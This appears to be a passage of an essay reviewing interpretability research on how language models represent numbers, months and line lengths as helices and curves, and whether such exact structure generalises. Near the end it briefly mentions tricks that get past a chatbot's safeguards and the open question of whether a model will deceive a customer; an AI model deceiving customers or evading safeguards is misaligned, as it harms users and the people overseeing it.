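Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined three open models with 6 to 8 billion weights as they added numbers below 100. They found that a model's activity on reading a number a is close to a combination of nine quantities: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair moves around a circle as a increases, and including a itself turns the circle into a helix. The circle with period 10 tracks the last digit, and the one with period 2 tracks whether the number is odd or even. These periods come from the decimal system, unlike the seemingly arbitrary frequencies that small networks trained on modular addition use.

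To add two numbers, the model combines their helices into a helix for the sum. In 47 + 38, the last digits are at 7/10 and 8/10 of a turn on the period-10 circle. These add up to one and a half turns, which ends at the position of 5, the last digit of 85. Suppose the model then scores each possible answer by its cosine on every circle, as the clock algorithm does, and gives the circles equal weight.

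| Answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 84 or 86 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 80 or 90 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 75 or 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

The short periods rule out the numbers next to 85. Only the longest period separates 85 from 75 and 95, so a noisy adder of this kind would tend to be wrong by exactly ten. 85 and 185 fall at the same point on every circle, and the straight part of the helix helps to distinguish them.

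Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use the helix. In GPT-J, their main example, they took a sum such as 12 + 38 and replaced the activity for 12 with the activity the helix formula gives for 47. They then measured how much this raised the model's score for 85, the answer to 47 + 38. On average, substituting the real activity for the new number raised the score for the new answer by 8.34, compared with 7.21 for the helix and 3.09 for a polynomial. The helix therefore reproduced about 86% of the effect. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not work, so the result isn't explained by the formula being flexible enough to fit anything.

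The helix formula does less well for multiplying by 1.5, where it reproduced only 66% of the effect, while a general-purpose statistical summary of the activity reproduced 85%. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's 4,587 most important neurons with fitted waves, the model kept about three-quarters of the performance it had with the real inputs. They also could not find the step where the model multiplies cosines and sines to combine the two helices, so they inferred that part of the algorithm. Formulas fit small networks much better. For example, *Assign and Add* (2026) reports a near-perfect match between the predicted waves and the neurons of a model trained on modular arithmetic.

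### An algorithm or a bag of rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied two of the same models and two versions of Llama 3, and concluded that language models have no algorithm for arithmetic. In their account, the models combine many simple rules that each slightly raise the scores of some answers. For 226 − 68, one neuron raises the score of every answer between 150 and 180, while others respond to features such as an even first number. The correct answer, 158, gets the highest total score even though no single rule produces it.

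They found that about 200 neurons per layer were enough for correct answers, and a computer program matched 91% of these neurons to at least one rule. When they removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems where that rule applied fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%. They also report that the circuit they isolated accounts for 96% of the model's performance on arithmetic. That figure is for the whole circuit, so the rules may explain less.

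The rule-based and wave-based accounts overlap. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 follows a rule, but its activity is also a wave with period 10. Nikankin and colleagues argue that an algorithm would be more reliable than these models are. But when they examined the model's mistakes, they found that plenty of rules still applied and that their total support for the right answer was only slightly weaker. A noisy version of the helix would fail in much the same way. *Close enough?* (2026), a paper on multiplication errors, cites a finding that researchers can predict a model's accuracy from how closely its representation of the answer follows sine waves, which favours the wave-based account. It also cites a third account, in which models have separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds.

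### Six months after August

Language models represent the months as points on a circle, in calendar order, so they might answer "What month is six months after August?" by rotating halfway around the circle, which would be addition modulo 12. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, using an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. They found that the model instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

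Their evidence comes mainly from transplants. They searched for the directions in the model's activity that carry the result, then copied the activity along those directions from one prompt to another. When they moved the result of the August question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. If it had worked modulo 12, it should have answered 2. The transplants also showed that the model sometimes calculated the correct sum without using it. It did this in 63% of trials on month questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, where the sum is 30.

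The addition takes place mostly in 28 neurons of one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other neurons left it at 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which fits the helix. One responds to the sum of an even and an odd number, and another to the sum of two even numbers. Nikankin and colleagues would call these rules, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would call them the period-2 part of the helix.

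This is the most direct test of whether language models use the algorithm found in small networks. Feucht and colleagues found the waves in the language model, but the prediction that it would use the circle of months to add was wrong. They could not find the circle at the position where the answer forms until several layers after the one where the model adds. They did not work out how the model turns 14 into February, and they warn that other models may work differently.

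### Counting the characters in a line

Many documents in a model's training data have lines of limited width. To predict where such a line ends, a model has to count characters, although its input doesn't include lengths. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one example, lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line has reached 42. "Tin" still fits, but "aluminum" would take the line to 51, so the model has to start a new line.

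The researchers averaged the model's activity for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions account for 95% of their variation. A straight-line fit also predicted the count very well, with an R² of 0.985, so researchers who relied on that fit alone might have missed the curve.

The curve lets the model compare the count with the line width. Attention compares two things by multiplying their representations and adding the products. If the model stored each length as a single number, a count of 42 and a width of 50 would give 2,100, while 49 and 50 would give 2,450, and neither product would indicate that the edge was near. On a curve, an attention head, which is part of the attention layer, can rotate the counts so that 42 lines up with a width of 50. The product is then largest when about eight characters remain. Distinguishing 5 remaining characters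 from 17 takes several heads with different rotations. After finding the first head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that there would be others.

The model stores the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Given one place where a line breaks and one where it continues, this boundary ranks them correctly 91% of the time. Removing the six dimensions that represent the character count seriously impaired only the prediction of line breaks. Replacing the average activity for a count of 42 with that for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

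A toy model explains the twists. The team placed 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracts its nearest neighbours along a chain and repels all the others. The points settle into a similar rippled curve because this shape keeps nearby counts together and distant ones apart in a small space. Physics-style reasoning therefore worked on a commercial language model, though it explains the curve's general shape and does not give an exact formula. The team also did not find out how the language model computes the line width from several earlier lines, or how it handles words made of several tokens.

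### Circles from word counts

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the circle of months from the statistics of text. It starts with word embeddings, simple language models that give each word a fixed list of numbers. Earlier work had shown that these models learn the strongest patterns in a table of how much more often each pair of words appears close together than chance would predict.

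Suppose that for two months this excess depends only on the number of months between them, d. Call it C(d). January and March are then as closely associated as June and August. A pattern in the table is a list of numbers that keeps its shape when multiplied by the table. A wave with one cycle per year has this property:

Σⱼ C(i − j) cos(2πj/12) = λ cos(2πi/12)

The sum runs over the months j, and λ is the sum of C(d) cos(2πd/12) over all distances d. Expanding the cosine of a sum also produces sine terms, but these cancel because the association is the same forwards and backwards. The sine wave works equally well, with the same λ, so the model learns both with equal strength. Plotting each month's cosine against its sine gives a circle.

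Faster waves are also patterns, but they are weaker, and they bend the circle into ripples. Karkada and colleagues found that the association between months falls roughly exponentially with distance. For an exponential fall, the strength of the wave with n cycles per year is proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²π²n²), where σ measures how slowly the association falls. If σ = 1, the second wave is about half as strong as the first, and the third is about a third as strong as the first.

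The researchers estimated σ from word counts in Wikipedia. The predicted shapes matched those in word embeddings and resembled those inside Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion weights. The theory gets the relative strengths of the waves about right but usually gets their absolute size wrong. It also works for years, which form an open curve because they don't repeat. The curve has kinks at the two world wars, where so many articles are about those years that the symmetry breaks.

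When Karkada and colleagues removed all information about months appearing together, the embeddings of the months still formed a circle in the right order. Words like "ski" appear more often near "December" than near "August", so they contain the same information about the seasons.

This derivation comes closest to what physicists hope for, because it starts from a symmetry of the data and arrives at a shape that is found in large models. But its proofs cover only word embeddings, and the shape does not show what algorithm a model uses. Llama, for example, represents the months in a circle but still converts August to 8 before adding.

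### Whether different models learn the same thing

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that different kinds of models are converging on a shared statistical representation of the world. They tested whether images that a vision model represents similarly have captions that a language model represents similarly. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this score reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement.

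In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show how much the evidence for exact structure can depend on the measure. They looked for waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in how models represent numbers, and found them in everything they examined, including transformers, other recent designs and word embeddings from the 2010s. They also found them in a count of how often each number appears in text, presumably because people favor round numbers.

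They then tested whether a simple classifier could read a number's last digit from its representation. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer with about 300 million weights scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, trained on the same text scored at chance, although its period-10 wave was stronger than the transformer's.

Two representations of numbers can have equally strong period-10 waves even if only one lets us read the last digit. Suppose a model represents each number below 100 by its last digit plus a hundredth of its tens digit. Then 37 becomes 7.03, and the last digit is easy to read. If the model adds the two digits instead, 28, 37 and 46 all become 10, and nobody can recover the last digit from that value. The period-10 wave is equally strong in both cases because the average value for numbers with the same last digit rises by one each time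 that digit does.

In another test, Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random one, preserving only how often each number appeared overall. The waves still appeared, but the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. A wave is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned arithmetic. Fu and colleagues apply this criticism to Nanda and colleagues' work on modular addition, but it is less damaging there because Nanda and colleagues also removed the waves and saw the network fail.

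The stricter test supports universality more than the LSTM result alone suggests. Pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion weights passed it almost perfectly, and the LSTM improved when the researchers added connections that skip over layers, a standard feature of modern networks. But the test compares only representations, and models that represent numbers similarly could use them differently.

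### Telling cats from dogs

The positive results all concern things that have a natural order or position, such as numbers, months, years and places on a map. Most of what language models learn is more like telling a cat from a dog, which nobody can write down a formula for. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their geometric method is straightforward for known continuous quantities but hard to apply to more complex concepts. Karkada and colleagues say that the shapes models use for hierarchies of categories remain unexplained.

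One reply is that a theory doesn't need to define concepts such as "cat". Kamb and Ganguli's formula takes a small diffusion model's training images as input and predicts the new images that the model will generate. The derivation for months takes a table of word counts as input. These formulas are short because they leave the complicated part to the data, just as the laws of motion don't include a list of the planets. This is a good defence of a theory of learning, but it's less useful to someone who wants to read a concept inside a model, because the complicated part is what they want to know.

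### Whether the missing theory is about data

The commenter on *Quick Paper Review* who wanted theorists to study data gives a good example of what theorists can't yet explain. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet engine, but nobody knows a principled way to calculate which two of these tasks are most alike from only a way to score each one.

The reviewer replied that generalization also depends on the learner, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. The experiments on numbers support both sides, because changing either the text or the network while keeping the other the same removed the usable structure. The derivation of the months circle is an early piece of a theory of data, because one assumption about word counts explains shapes in several kinds of model. Seasons and distances have an obvious symmetry to start from, but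 no one has proposed a similar one for jokes, legal arguments or computer programs, so it's unclear how widely this approach will apply.

### A physics, a biology and a psychology

Simon and colleagues' comparison with physics, biology and psychology led a reader of the review to ask whether there will be a theory of biology or a formal theory of psychology. If neural networks are more like animals than gases, researchers may end up with a long catalogue of parts and behaviors instead of a general theory.

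Another commenter borrowed a distinction from physics. Almost any thin vapour behaves like an ideal gas, whatever it is made of, but the force needed to break a piece of metal depends on the flaws in that particular piece. Similarly, some properties of a neural network may hold across many networks, while others may depend on the details of one. Scaling laws seem to be general in this way, while a trick that gets past one chatbot's safeguards seems to depend more on the details of that chatbot.

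Some parts of biology can also be described exactly. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described the nerve impulse with a few equations that are still in use, although no equation describes a brain. Similarly, in the work on line breaks, Gurnee and colleagues first tried to test their own guesses about how the model counts, without success. They made progress after cataloguing the model's features with a relative of the sparse autoencoder, and only then found the curve that simplified the catalogue. They compare these features to the brain cells that track an animal's position. So a physicist may well be able to explain a part of a network after someone working like a biologist has found it. Neither approach shows whether a company's model will deceive a customer, a question closer to psychology.

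### What happens to a result as models grow

In *What's the difference*, Liu proposes sorting results from small models by what happens to them as models grow. A phenomenon may become more pronounced (expansion), fade (shrinkage) or turn into something else (transformation). Critics who trust only scale expect shrinkage, while Liu is betting on the other two. He says he would side more firmly with the critics if everything turned out to shrink.

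Arithmetic structure seems to change form between small models and large ones. The waves that small models use for modular addition reappear in Llama with decimal periods, as part of a different algorithm. Llama does not seem to add modulo 12 directly, and Feucht and colleagues report that it is surprisingly bad at modular arithmetic when explicitly asked to do it. But after the fact, almost any difference between a small model and a large one can count as a change of form, so such a change supports the study of toy models only if someone predicts the new form in advance.

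There is good reason to expect the structure found in small models to change in large ones. *What cognitive science can learn from AI* (2026) argues that a system that learns many tasks from varied data may solve each of them differently from a system that learns only one. It describes an experiment in which Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers to infer a rule from a few examples. With little variety in the training problems, a network behaved as if no other problems existed. Past a certain level of variety, it could also solve new ones. The essay also warns against "setting your own homework", or designing a toy problem around the structure researchers hope to find. Modular addition is open to this objection because it works like adding hours on a clock face, which waves naturally describe.

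A reader of the essay objected that psychologists often learn a lot from simple experiments because they run them on people who grew up in a complicated world. This argument applies to the work on months and line breaks, where researchers gave simple tasks to a model trained on ordinary text, but not to a network trained only on modular addition. The essay recommends linking simple explanations to large models with the transplant method that Feucht and colleagues used.

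### Base 12 and a random sample of skills

Training a language model on text in which every number is in base 12 would help settle the question. If the waves come from how people write numbers, their periods should change from 2, 5 and 10 to divisors of 12, such as 3, 4 and 6. Before training begins, theorists could publish predictions of how strong each wave will be and how the model will add months. The experiment would need only a modest amount of compute, since Fu and colleagues ran their controlled experiments on models with about 300 million weights. If the predictions were correct, they would show that theorists can predict how exact structure changes with the data, at least for numbers.

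The larger experiment would test how typical the successes are, which nobody knows because researchers have looked for formulas where they expected to find them. Eric Michaud and colleagues have already sorted the predictions of a small language model into 400 groups that seem to involve separate skills, such as breaking lines at a fixed width. Someone could make a similar list for a much larger model and draw 50 skills at random. One team would try to write an explicit formula for the part of the network behind each skill. A second team would replace that part with the formula and measure how much of the performance on new text remained.

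The teams would have to agree on a maximum length for the formulas, since a long enough formula could copy the network. If short formulas kept nearly all the performance for most of the 50 skills, including some like telling cats from dogs, exact structure would be a general property of large models. If they worked only for counting, dates and maps, exact structure would be specific to those subjects.
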